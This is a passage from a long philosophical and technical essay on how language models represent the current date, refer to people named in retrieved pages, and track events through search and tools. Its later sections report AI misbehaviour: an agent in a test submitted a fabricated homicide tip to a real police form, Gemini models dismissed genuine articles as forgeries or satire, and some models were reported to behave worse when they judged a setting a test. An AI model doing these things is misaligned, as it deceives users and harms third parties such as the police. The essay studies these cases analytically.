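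They also tried replacing the year with an event. A model that had learned when the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina would take place, and had a roughly correct estimate of the current year, should give "will" a higher probability than the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The OLMo2 models gave the past tense a higher probability for nearly every event, including those after their cutoff. This is suggestive, but sentences that begin with "During" and a famous event usually report something that has happened, and models this small may not have learned the dates.

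Facts that change with time were no better a guide. When asked for the most recent holder of 18 titles, such as the host of the last Summer Olympics, the base models gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and the current one 4% of the time. If the models used a single view of the date for both facts and verbs, the two should have agreed much more closely.

Some of the evidence shows that the model has learned more than one string of words. The tense-based year stayed about the same with other sentence openings and a much larger set of verbs. The weight edit for tense used training phrases such as "In [year] she", and it still changed what followed "In [year] there". However, the direction that controls tense is not entirely specific to years. Copying its value from a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945", where the number isn't a year, still made the tense follow the number over 90% of the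 time in several early layers, but it worked much less well in later layers. The early layers may therefore represent only the size of a four-digit number, which later layers treat as a date if the context calls for it.

The deflationary account is probably right about where the tense-based year comes from, but the counts behind that year still depend on when people were writing, much as the counts behind the map of cities depend on where the cities are. If the training text had ended in 2015, the switch from "was" to "will" would have come earlier. So the tense-based year carries information, loosely defined, about roughly when the training text ended. It would also have to combine with the rest of what the model has stored to count as a belief about the date, and the experiments with events and recent facts give no sign that it does.

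### What this leaves open about commercial models

The experiments on training, internal mechanisms and weight editing all used OLMo2 models with 1 or 7 billion weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune or edit several of the larger models, so they tested only prompting on the newer ones, which had at most 27 billion weights. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with size, though the largest Qwen model had the best result for tense. These figures aren't a safe basis for predicting whether today's commercial models would do better or worse.

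The associative task also measures only the next word a model predicts. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that first worked out that 2030 is in the past could choose its verb tenses accordingly, whatever its habits. The tense-based year might then be irrelevant to its finished answers, or the old habit might still show in sentences where the model has no reason to think about the date.

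OLMo2's stated year closely matched its cutoff, but commercial models may match less well. Pęzik and colleagues compared the cutoff each developer gives with the one its model gives. Anthropic gave August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus, while the model gave 2021. For Claude Sonnet 4, the dates were January 2025 and April 2024. A model's stated cutoff isn't the same as the year it takes to be current, but these answers suggest that the dates a commercial model states can lag well behind its training data. A stated year also isn't always easy to change. In 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected the current date when a user gave it. Outside researchers would need Gemini 3's next-word probabilities to test whether its verbs would have been easier to change, and its weights to repeat the editing experiments.

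## A person first named in a retrieved page

Knowing the date wouldn't help a frozen model name someone who became known after its training ended. Suppose a schoolteacher named Marit Oakes sets out from the Canary Islands on 20 October 2026 to row alone across the Atlantic. A model with a June 2026 cutoff has no training text about her. If a user asks whether anyone is rowing the Atlantic alone this autumn, the model can name Oakes only if a search puts her name into its context.

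### How the name reaches the context

A search system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how software cuts documents into passages and indexes them. A search can't find a report about Oakes until the software has indexed it.

Where the software cuts a document can affect whom a passage seems to be about. Simple programs cut after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a thought. One passage might end with Oakes's name and the next begin "She turned back on Tuesday". In a method called late chunking, the software computes vectors for the whole document before dividing them into passages, so the index entry for the second passage can reflect that it is about Oakes. This makes the passage easier to find. But the text placed in the context still begins with "She", and if it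 appears next to a passage about another rower, the model may take "She" to mean that rower.

The system may first have to decide whether to search. Some systems ask the model whether it can answer without searching, although Tang and colleagues warn that models' replies to this question are unreliable. If the system searches, it needs a query. In a method called HyDE, a language model writes a hypothetical answer, and the system looks for passages that resemble it. A model that was not trained on anything about Oakes would have to make up the details, which might match a report about someone else.

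The search software scores the indexed passages against the query. Sparse methods such as BM25 match terms that the query and passage share, so they work well for an unusual surname but miss paraphrases. Dense methods compare vectors, so a question about rowing the Atlantic alone can match a report of a "solo ocean crossing". The software then places the text of the few highest-scoring passages in the model's context.

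Many systems repeat these steps. Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, review systems in which the results of one search affect whether the system searches again and what it searches for. In this example, a search for Atlantic rowers returns a report that names Oakes. The model then searches for "Marit Oakes" to find out more about her, which it could not have done before the report gave it her name.

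### Attaching facts to a new name

Attention lets the vectors for later tokens in the passage take up information from the name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the last token of a long name doesn't generally store the whole name. "Mandelbrot" is much harder to recover from the activations for its final "t" than "France", which is a single token. But the paper also points out that a model can use attention to find a name already in the context and copy it. When "Marit Oakes" appears in the answer, the model has most likely copied it from the page.

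Copying the name isn't enough if the page also mentions a second rower, Jonas Pell, who is rowing from Portugal. The model has to keep each rower paired with the right port. Researchers call this binding. Ordinary facts can be stored in the weights, but a pairing that first appears in the context can only be in the activations.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with short texts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries. They proposed that a model adds a tag to the vectors for each name and the country that goes with it:

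activation for name *e* in pair *k* = f(*e*) + b(*k*)

activation for country *a* in pair *k* = g(*a*) + c(*k*)

Here f(*e*) depends only on the name and g(*a*) only on the country, while b(*k*) and c(*k*) are matching tags for the pair. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags for the two pairs and used it to switch the tags on the names in a model with 30 billion weights. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 1%, because it now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Switching the countries' tags as well brought accuracy back to 97–99%, and adding random vectors had almost no effect.

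This mechanism doesn't require the model to know anything about the names. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on arbitrary tokens in fresh pairings, so that no stored association could give the answer. The networks learned to use tags of the same kind. Altering the tags changed the answer every time if any token could serve as either a name or an attribute during training, and 44% of the time if each token always had the same role. Varied training text therefore seems to favour a general binding mechanism that a model can apply to a name it has never encountered.

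Binding becomes less reliable when a page mentions many people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with questions such as "Who loves pie?" after the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". A model can find Ann by using the position of the second clause, by looking up the name bound to "pie", or by following a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". In a list of twenty groups, position worked well at the beginning and the end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour and often led to neighbouring entries. The other two mechanisms partly compensate. If they failed, the model might assign Oakes the port of the rower listed after her.

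Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many bindings open models with up to 12 billion weights could hold. They recorded the number of pairs at which a model's recall fell below the midpoint between chance and its score for a single pair. The median was 3 for models trained by methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that the models it tested represented the current and previous entities in a text largely separately, and could use the previous one in fewer ways. But it also found that newer commercial models could do a task that required more than this, so these figures don't show how many rowers a current commercial model could keep apart.

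### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model's activations also show whether it has learned much about a named person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested this with basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about the person or thing right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components, with only a few active at once. Some components were active almost exclusively for known names and others almost exclusively for unknown ones, including the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

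They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs. The "unknown" component was active for 53–76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the "known" component for 6–22%. Since the songs exist, an active "unknown" component indicates that the model has learned little about a name, not that the name refers to nothing. The model should therefore process "Marit Oakes" much as it would the name of an invented rower.

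These components affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in a small chat model, it refused nearly every question about unknown names. When they strengthened the "known" component, it invented details about Wilson Brown. The interventions also changed attention in the parts of the network that carry stored facts from a name to the point where the model predicts its answer. These parts attend less to unknown names.

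Later work found similar signals in other models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka changed one direction in a single layer of Gemma-4-12B. Pushing it one way raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing it the other way lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka adds that recognising a name is distinct from being right about the person, and that the two change differently as models get larger. A system that searched only for unfamiliar names would probably search for Oakes, but it might not search for a famous governor who had just left office, even though that search would be just as necessary.

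The experiments on familiarity asked about names without supplying a page about them, so they don't show how well a model can use an unfamiliar name when it has such a page. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and made ten versions of each, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. All nine models they tested reasoned less accurately about the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7 percentage points on some kinds of question. The models rarely gave the answer that would have been right for the original article, so they weren't simply repeating stored facts. A model can use a page about Oakes, but it will probably make more mistakes than it would with a page about a famous rower.

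### From Oakes to the answer

Suppose a woman tells a reporter that her name is Oakes, and the reporter writes an article about her. Software copies and indexes the article, and a search later places a passage from it in a language model's context. The model copies the name into its answer. Since this chain of uses begins with Oakes, the causal-historical theory implies that the name in the answer refers to her, even though the model's weights have not changed.

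*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* supports a similar conclusion without attributing intentions to the model. Lederman and Mahowald count the prompt, along with the training data, among the human texts from which a model's words can inherit reference. A retrieved article is also human text in the context, so the same reasoning should cover it. To test roughly whether a model passes on a feature of its input, they suggest asking whether the output would reliably lack that feature if the input did. The copied name passes this test, because the answer would have named Pell instead if the article had been about him.

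It is harder to say what replaces the intention to use a name as others do. Koch's answer was that pretraining adjusts a model's weights until it uses words as they are used in the training texts. That can't explain how the model continues the use of "Marit Oakes", because it was never trained on text about her. But training did produce general mechanisms for copying names and keeping facts attached to them. Perhaps that is enough, just as someone who has learned how names work doesn't need a separate lesson for each new name.

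This machinery can't determine by itself who a name refers to. Li and Webb's networks bound tokens that stood for nothing, and the models in *MemoReason* answered questions about people who didn't exist. If the reporter had invented Oakes, the model could have bound her name to the Canary Islands in the same way, perhaps with identical activations. Only the article's history would show whether the name referred to anyone.

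The model is in much the same position as someone who hears about Oakes in a café from a person who has read the article. Both depend on what the reporter chose to mention, and both can repeat the reporter's mistakes. If the reporter misheard her surname as "Oates", the café conversation and the model's answer would still be about her, because the reporter used the misspelt name for her.

Someone who watches Oakes leave has a different kind of access. They can think about "that woman in the boat" without knowing her name, and they might notice a crack in her oar that the reporter missed. A photograph in the article could give the model some of this access, because it would show the crack whether or not the photographer had noticed it. But it wouldn't show the oar breaking ten minutes later, which someone still watching from the quay might see. These differences affect how easily anyone can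 find out that the article is wrong, but they don't prevent the model's use of "Oakes" from referring to her, because Kripke's theory doesn't require every speaker to have been on the quay.

The person in the café may remember Oakes for years, but once the context ends, the model loses what the page added unless other software saves some of it and supplies it again later. If the next user asks for the name of an Atlantic rower and the model has no search tool, it can give Oakes's name only by chance.

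When the context ends, the model can no longer bring Oakes up or answer questions about her, but her name still refers to her. The first user can save the answer, and it will still be about Oakes, much as a letter is still about its subject after the writer has forgotten them. If the next user has heard of Oakes elsewhere and types "Marit Oakes", the model can inherit the name's reference from that message. It may then reply that Oakes is a retired Norwegian skier. If the model is continuing the user's use of the name, that reply is a false claim about the rower, even though the model has no information about her.

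### Four kinds of access

Whether the model can track what Oakes does is a separate question. Suppose she gives up and turns back at 06:00 on Tuesday 10 November, and a newspaper reports it at 16:00 that day. Compare this with the case where she rows on. In the table, the fixed store is a set of documents copied on 1 November, the daily index adds new pages at 02:00 each night, and the sensor feed comes from a beacon that sends the boat's position every ten minutes.

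| What the model can use | Would its state differ if she had rowed on? | Shortest delay after she turns back |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | No | Never |
| Fixed document store | No | Never |
| Daily index | Yes, if a search finds the report | 20 hours |
| Sensor feed | Yes, if the model requests the positions | About 10–20 minutes |

The fixed store still gives the model information about events after its training, which its weights can't provide. If Oakes had postponed her departure on 20 October, the documents copied on 1 November would have been different, and so would the activations the model computes from them. The store tracks events only up to the day of the copy, so it resembles a later training cutoff, except that the new information reaches only the context.

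With the daily index, the delay has several parts:

delay = time until someone reports the event + time until the index adds the report + time until the model receives it

If the newspaper published its report at 03:00 on Wednesday instead, the report would just miss that night's index update and would be added at 02:00 on Thursday, 44 hours after Oakes turned back. Even then, the model's state would change only if someone asked a question that led to a search and the report ranked high enough to reach the context.

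Search results can also change when the fact hasn't. Poudel and colleagues point out that the open web may offer current information, but that its pages come and go, disagree with one another and vary in authority. A newspaper could take down its report of Oakes's return while an older article about her departure stayed online. A model that gave the right answer on Thursday might then say on Friday that she was still heading west.

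The beacon replaces the reporter, but there is still a delay. It takes at least two positions after the turn to show that the boat is heading back, and satellite transmission adds a little more time. The delay after a reading enters the context can be much longer, because that text doesn't change when the boat moves. If a user requests her position at 05:50 and keeps talking to the model until 08:00, the 05:50 reading is still the latest in the context unless the model requests another.

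If the model requests another reading, both positions will be in the context, and it has to use the later one. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, identified a small group of attention mechanisms in Gemma and Llama models that updates a binding when the text changes an entity's state. Such mechanisms can update the position when a new reading arrives, but not between readings.

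A "live" feed therefore differs from a daily index in the length of its delay, and an index updated every ten minutes could be as fast as the beacon. Human perception isn't instantaneous either. A lookout who checks the horizon every 15 minutes could notice a change in the boat's course later than a program that reads the beacon.

A faster source may track fewer facts. The beacon tracks the boat, not Oakes. If a passing ship picked her up and left the boat drifting, the beacon would go on sending positions, and the model might wrongly conclude that she was still on board. The newspaper would probably report the rescue the same day. How live a model's access is therefore depends on which fact we mean as well as how long the news takes to arrive.

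### Stored states and temporary ones

Retrieval adds nothing about Oakes to the weights, but the model processes the page using what the weights already store about rowing, the Atlantic and the Canary Islands. Its temporary state for Oakes therefore depends both on what people wrote before the cutoff and on what the reporter wrote afterwards.

These two contributions can be separated to some extent. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that models had to recall from their weights with answers they had to take from a passage. As a model began to answer, its activations differed between the two cases, and the difference was easier to detect in the higher layers. This gives some support to treating a stored fact and a fact from a page as different states, even when both are about the same person.

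Teleosemantics has to explain how the temporary state can be about Oakes when training never selected a state for carrying information about her. One answer is that training selected the machinery that produces the state. If that machinery has the function of attaching information to whichever person a text is about, a state it produces from the article can have the function of carrying information about Oakes. Similarly, a beaver's alarm slap can warn of danger at a time and place where no beaver has slapped before. This answer depends on whether training gave the machinery a function involving people in the world or only words in a text, a question that also arose for pretraining and ratings.

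A namesake makes the difference between stored and temporary states clearer. Suppose the training data included articles about a golfer who was also called Marit Oakes. The model's weights might then store facts about the golfer, and some of these could affect the activations for the name in the article about the rower. If the model answered that the rower had won a golf tournament, its answer would be a false claim about the rower, because the article and the question are about her. The stored facts would still be about the golfer despite the retrieved page, and the model would use the same facts if the next user asked about the golfer without a search.

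## Gemini 3 and search results from after its training

In the examples about Marit Oakes, the model treated each retrieved page as a true report. Google's Gemini 3 didn't always do this at its release in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, told the model that it was 2025, and it rejected the date. He gave it articles and images from that year, and it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in Google's image results as signs that the thumbnails were AI-generated. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account at length.

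Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right. He suspected that he had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024.

Some suspicion was reasonable, since people do test models with forged images. But every conversation with a released model takes place after its training text ends, so unfamiliar events are normal, and the model should have given considerable weight to many consistent articles about 2025. The "giveaways" are harder to excuse, because the model was describing signs of forgery in real pictures and articles.

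Users had reported similar trouble with the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user describes showing the model a security camera picture. At first the model said the year was wrong. The user eventually persuaded it that the information came from 2025, but it still placed itself in April 2024 and concluded that the user was writing from the future. So a model can accept a report as true and still be wrong about the current date.

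### Right answers from supposed fiction

Access to search doesn't always remove the doubt. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman published parts of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. When he asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but it had written in its trace that search results mentioning a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire".

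Another question was about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House. The trace described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing the model. The model then decided to answer as though the results described current reality. When Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026, the trace included a faulty system clock and a request for predictions as possible explanations. He says the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer in the end.

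Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had a similar experience when she asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. According to the trace, the model treated her newsletter as fiction set in that month and doubted that GPT-5, an OpenAI model already in use, was real. Its suggested edits did not reveal this.

People published these traces because they were odd, so they don't show how often the doubt occurs. The answers are also sometimes wrong. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that the model gave references with made-up links, then explained why it thought 2026 hadn't happened yet.

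The traces may also be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answers. Blair notes that Google shows users a lightly summarised version, and even a complete trace might not match the computation behind the answer. The model could have copied "Hegseth" from the search results much as it would copy "Oakes", regardless of what it had written about satire. Researchers could test whether the doubts affect the answer by deleting them from a trace, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes.

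### What a doubted sentence is about

Three things are easy to confuse in these cases: what a sentence is about, whether the model treats it as true, and whether the final answer fits the facts. Gottlob Frege separated the first two when he distinguished grasping a thought from judging it to be true. Anyone who considers a question grasps a thought without yet judging whether it is true. Here, a model counts as treating a sentence as true if it uses the sentence as a premise about the actual world.

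Names in a text can still refer to real people when a reader takes the text for fiction. Tolstoy made up much of what Napoleon says and does in *War and Peace*, but the name still refers to the emperor, because Tolstoy got it from people who used it for the emperor. So even if Kaufman's search results had been satire, "Vance" in them would have referred to the actual vice president.

"GPT-5" is a harder case. Gemini 3 classed the name as fictional, like "Sherlock Holmes", which Arthur Conan Doyle introduced for a story and which, on the usual view, refers to no real person. Someone might conclude that "GPT-5" in the trace also refers to nothing, since the model wasn't using it for anything it treated as real.

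But suppose a woman finds the newspaper report about Oakes and mistakes it for a short story. If she tells a friend that Oakes turned back on Tuesday, she passes on a fact about Oakes without realising it. She got the name from the report and uses it for whoever the report is about, so her mistake is about what kind of text she has read. By the same reasoning, if the model's words refer at all, its claim that GPT-5 isn't real is a false claim about GPT-5. Koch's condition for keeping a name's reference supports this, because someone who mistakes a report for fiction doesn't plan to use the name for something else, as someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" does.

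"In this scenario, Vance is vice president" is partly about a scenario, and there was no scenario. The answer about Hegseth, that he "currently" leads the department, had no such qualification. "Currently" refers to the time when the word is used, so the answer was true whatever the trace contained. Similarly, a barrister can argue from the premise that her client is innocent without believing it, and if he is innocent, what she says is true.

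Chatbots can also reject a real event without first looking for evidence. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) discusses a test by the magazine *Wired*, run hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT answered that the capture hadn't happened. Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that any such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Two days after the raid, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, CJR attributes the different answers to the system searching inconsistently.

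CJR is too generous when it calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate for mentioning that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". That clause was true, but the answer also denied outright that an American invasion had led to his capture, and the denial was false by the time Perplexity produced it. The denial still referred to Maduro, just as a correct answer would have.

Sometimes the model's answer agrees with its suspicion. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reproduces a response in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to judge a statement giving the winning numbers of a lottery draw from over two decades earlier. The model wrote that the numbers were probably "a fabricated test" and answered "False". The suspicion may have led to that answer, but the model might also have answered "False" because it had no stored numbers to compare with the statement.

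### Where the doubt comes from

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* gives a reason to think that the 2024 end of Gemini's training text doesn't fully explain why it doubts later material, though that is the simplest explanation. The company's interpretability team gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. It counted a response as "date confusion" if the model doubted, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was really 2026. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed date confusion.

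The team then fine-tuned copies of a pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with different sets of answers. Date confusion appeared in the copy trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in copies trained on answers from other companies' models. All the copies had the same pretraining, so they had the same cutoff, apart from any later information in the answers. An old cutoff may therefore be necessary for the confusion, but it isn't enough to cause it.

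Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for just those prompts was enough to produce date confusion, and using the other answers for just those prompts was enough to prevent it. But deleting those prompts made almost no difference. The team suggests that the doubt is so consistent with the rest of Gemini's answers that a model trained on them learns it without direct examples.

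Blair had guessed that Gemini 3 came to expect a test everywhere because Google trained it too heavily on tests through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behave much like the released versions, including in how often they recognise that they are in a test. The final stage of Gemini's own training is therefore unlikely to be responsible. But a model can pick up the trait from another model's answers, so an earlier model may have acquired it as Blair describes and passed it on.

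A reader of the Google DeepMind post ran a quick comparison of open models. Google's Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did, so the problem probably isn't confined to Google.

### Judging an article and relying on it

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) provide more systematic evidence from newer models. They study systems that retrieve news to forecast share prices, elections and other events. In one experiment, they assembled 195 sets of passages, each with one article about an invented event and four passages of genuine news. They showed each passage separately to four models, told them the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

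| Model | Genuine news called fabricated | Invented articles called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 91.8% |
| Four models together | 45.7% | 97.9% |

Since a fifth of the passages were invented, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passage was invented if a model called it fabricated:

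P(invented | called fabricated) = (0.2 × 0.979) / (0.2 × 0.979 + 0.8 × 0.457) ≈ 0.35.

If only one passage in a hundred were invented, the probability would be about 0.02, and nearly every alarm would be false.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They can evidently rank the passages by how suspicious they seem, but they use the wrong threshold when they judge each one alone. The ranking may have been fairly easy, because each fabricated passage bore directly on the question the system had to forecast.

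The models behaved very differently when they had to make a forecast. In systems that searched once and then answered, the invented event was the stated reason for 95% of forecasts, and only 6% of the written explanations included any doubt about it. When an invented article contradicted a model's original forecast, placing the article at the top of the context reversed the forecast 82% of the time on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. Rerunning the stock forecasts without the article reversed 17% of them. Genuine articles in the same position changed 22% of decisions on stock questions, compared with 64% for invented ones.

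The same model can therefore label an article fabricated in one call and base a forecast on it in another. Zhang and Stadie point out that the forecasting task requires a model to weigh evidence, not to check it. Asking whether a passage is fabricated may also suggest that it is. Whether a model treats a report as true thus seems to depend on the task. Similarly, the year OLMo2 took to be current depended on whether the researchers asked for it or inferred it from verb tense.

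Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the AIA Forecaster from its published description. In this system, ten agents search and make forecasts, and a supervisor model reviews them. With the invented article in the context, the supervisor's output in 29% of runs included a warning that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the system replaces the agents' average with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so most of these doubts didn't affect the result.

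The invented articles contradicted a model's forecasts, not facts it had learned. Zhang and Stadie cite earlier work on conflicts with learned facts, which shows that models tend to follow a coherent passage over what they have memorised, and that the style and amount of the evidence affect how strongly they do so. Gemini 3's rejection of one article after another looks unusual compared with those results. It is less clear how a model settles such a conflict internally. Earlier work on knowledge attribution found that probes can detect whether an answer draws on a passage or on the weights, but that doesn't explain why the model used one source instead of the other.

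### Evidence that arrives and is discounted

When Karpathy pasted an article into the chat, events from 2025 affected the model's activations. If those events had gone differently, the article would have been different, and the model would have found different "giveaways" in it. Some of its states therefore tracked the events, with whatever delay the reporting added. But its answer about the date did not, because the model kept rejecting 2025 whichever articles he supplied. To track anything that happens after training, a model needs a causal link from the world to its context, and its answer tracks the fact only if the model also uses the information that link provides.

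In Kaufman's example, the answer probably tracked the fact despite the doubts in the trace. If someone else had led the Department of War, that person's name would have appeared in the search results and presumably in the answer. Someone could test this by altering the search results and leaving everything else the same.

A model that relies on everything it retrieves has the opposite problem. It would make the same forecast whether an event had happened or someone had merely published a convincing story about it. Its forecasts depend on what people publish, which usually, but not always, depends on what has happened.

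A lack of news reports can also mislead a model. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that called a video of a real construction accident fake on the grounds that the injury was "highly improbable". On the same collection of videos, failed searches led to verdicts that events were fabricated, even though some may have happened in places with little English-language reporting.

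If Gemini writes "satire" when search results conflict with what its weights store, the word may be a sign that something has changed since training, and it should appear more often as the model ages. How often it appears would then be a rough measure of how out of date the model is, even though the model mislabels the change as satire.

Such doubts can also affect what a model does. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that Gemini sometimes takes more undesired actions when its reasoning describes an environment as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Those environments were artificial. If a model made the same judgement about a real website, its requests would still reach the site and could do real damage.

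## An agent that acts on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to think of example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

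Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several kinds of unintended action. The company says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the form submission. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information about the homicide and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

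### What the tip was about

Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This explains the model's purpose but doesn't settle whether it took the site to be real. A model could produce example content if it treated the form as a mock-up, if it treated it as a working form, or if it had no internal state that distinguished the two. Anthropic adds that its view may change with further analysis. In its assessment of some separate and more serious incidents, Anthropic regretted having drawn strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements about them.

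The form would have sent the tip in any of these cases. Similarly, if someone in a furniture showroom reports an imaginary fire on a telephone they take for a prop, a fire engine will still come if the line is connected, although the caller's belief about the telephone affects how much we blame them.

The effects are also weak evidence of what the model's words referred to. Suppose Anthropic had run the test on an exact copy of the page, on a server with no connection to the police. No tip would have reached the police site, but the model might have computed the same activations and written the same tip. On the causal-historical theory, "this case" would still have referred to the actual murder, because the copied text came from people who were writing about it.

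Some of the tip's words depended on the page, but others didn't depend on anything the model had read about a suspect. If the page had named a different street, the tip would presumably have named that one. But the model would have reported the same sighting whoever had walked down the street, and "the description" had nothing to refer to. It is harder to say what "I" referred to. By Kaplan's rule it refers to the writer, so if the model counts as the writer, the tip is false, because the model saw no one. If nothing counts as the writer, "I" refers to nobody, although a detective would naturally have taken it to refer to a member of the public. The police complained that the system had presented fabricated information as though it came from a person who knew about the killing.

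### From a tool call to the next step

A model that can do this is usually called an agent. Ordinary software connects it to the web and runs a loop. The context first lists the tools the model can use, such as one that opens a page and one that fills in a field. When the model generates text in the format of a tool call, the software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then generates its next words from the whole context, including the new result, and those words may be another call. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

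Poudel and colleagues divide the work of a searching agent into six functions: planning, querying, retrieving, integrating the result, verifying and stopping. A single model may perform all of them. Their definition of such an agent excludes a program that always runs three searches, whatever the first one returns.

The loop seems to supply the rules that Putnam's talking machine lacked, which lead from experience to words and from words to action. His examples were about apples, so suppose an agent has to order a kilo from a grocer. It opens the grocer's page, finds twelve kilos in stock, and writes "I'll order a kilo of apples". It then generates a call that places the order, and a van delivers the apples the next morning.

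The agent turns words into action rather well here, even though it only sends text and people at the warehouse do the rest. People who order apples by telephone also only talk, and we still think their word "apples" has an effect. Some tools don't need a human reader. If the agent sends a command to a heating system, software opens a valve and the room gets warmer.

Going from experience to words is less direct, because the agent doesn't see the apples. It gets a stock count from a database, which a warehouse worker or a barcode scanner has updated. The count still depends on the apples. If every apple in the world vanished tonight, it would soon fall to zero, and the agent would stop saying that it could order some. Putnam denied that his machine referred to apples because its talk would go on unchanged if they disappeared. That reason doesn't apply to the agent, at least while it is checking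 the stock.

However, a speaker needs a rule as well as a connection. Putnam's speaker doesn't just happen to go to the shop after saying "I am going to buy some apples". Someone who has mastered those words knows which actions go with them. Similarly, someone who has mastered "I may have information about this case" sends it to the police only if they might have some. Haiku 4.5 had a form that led from its words to the police records, but on this occasion the words and the action didn't go together in the right way. The tool supplied the connection, but any rule about when to use the tool had to come from the weights or the instructions.

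The loop also doesn't prove that the agent's words refer. Passing Putnam's test isn't necessary for reference, because the sailor on the submarine can refer to his house without any present contact with it. Passing isn't sufficient either. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature and acts on it, but few people would say that it talks about the room. The loop helps a frozen model say true things about apples if its word "apple" already refers to them. If the word doesn't refer, connecting the model to a grocer isn't enough to give it a referent.

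### Adding search after training, or training with it

On a teleosemantic theory, it matters whether a model got its tools during training or afterwards. A developer can take a finished model and put instructions for a search tool in its context. ReAct, an early method of this kind, prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The model can use the results because pretraining and ratings have already made it good at following instructions and reading passages. But no search result has ever affected its weights, so training can't have favoured any of its states for handling search results in particular.

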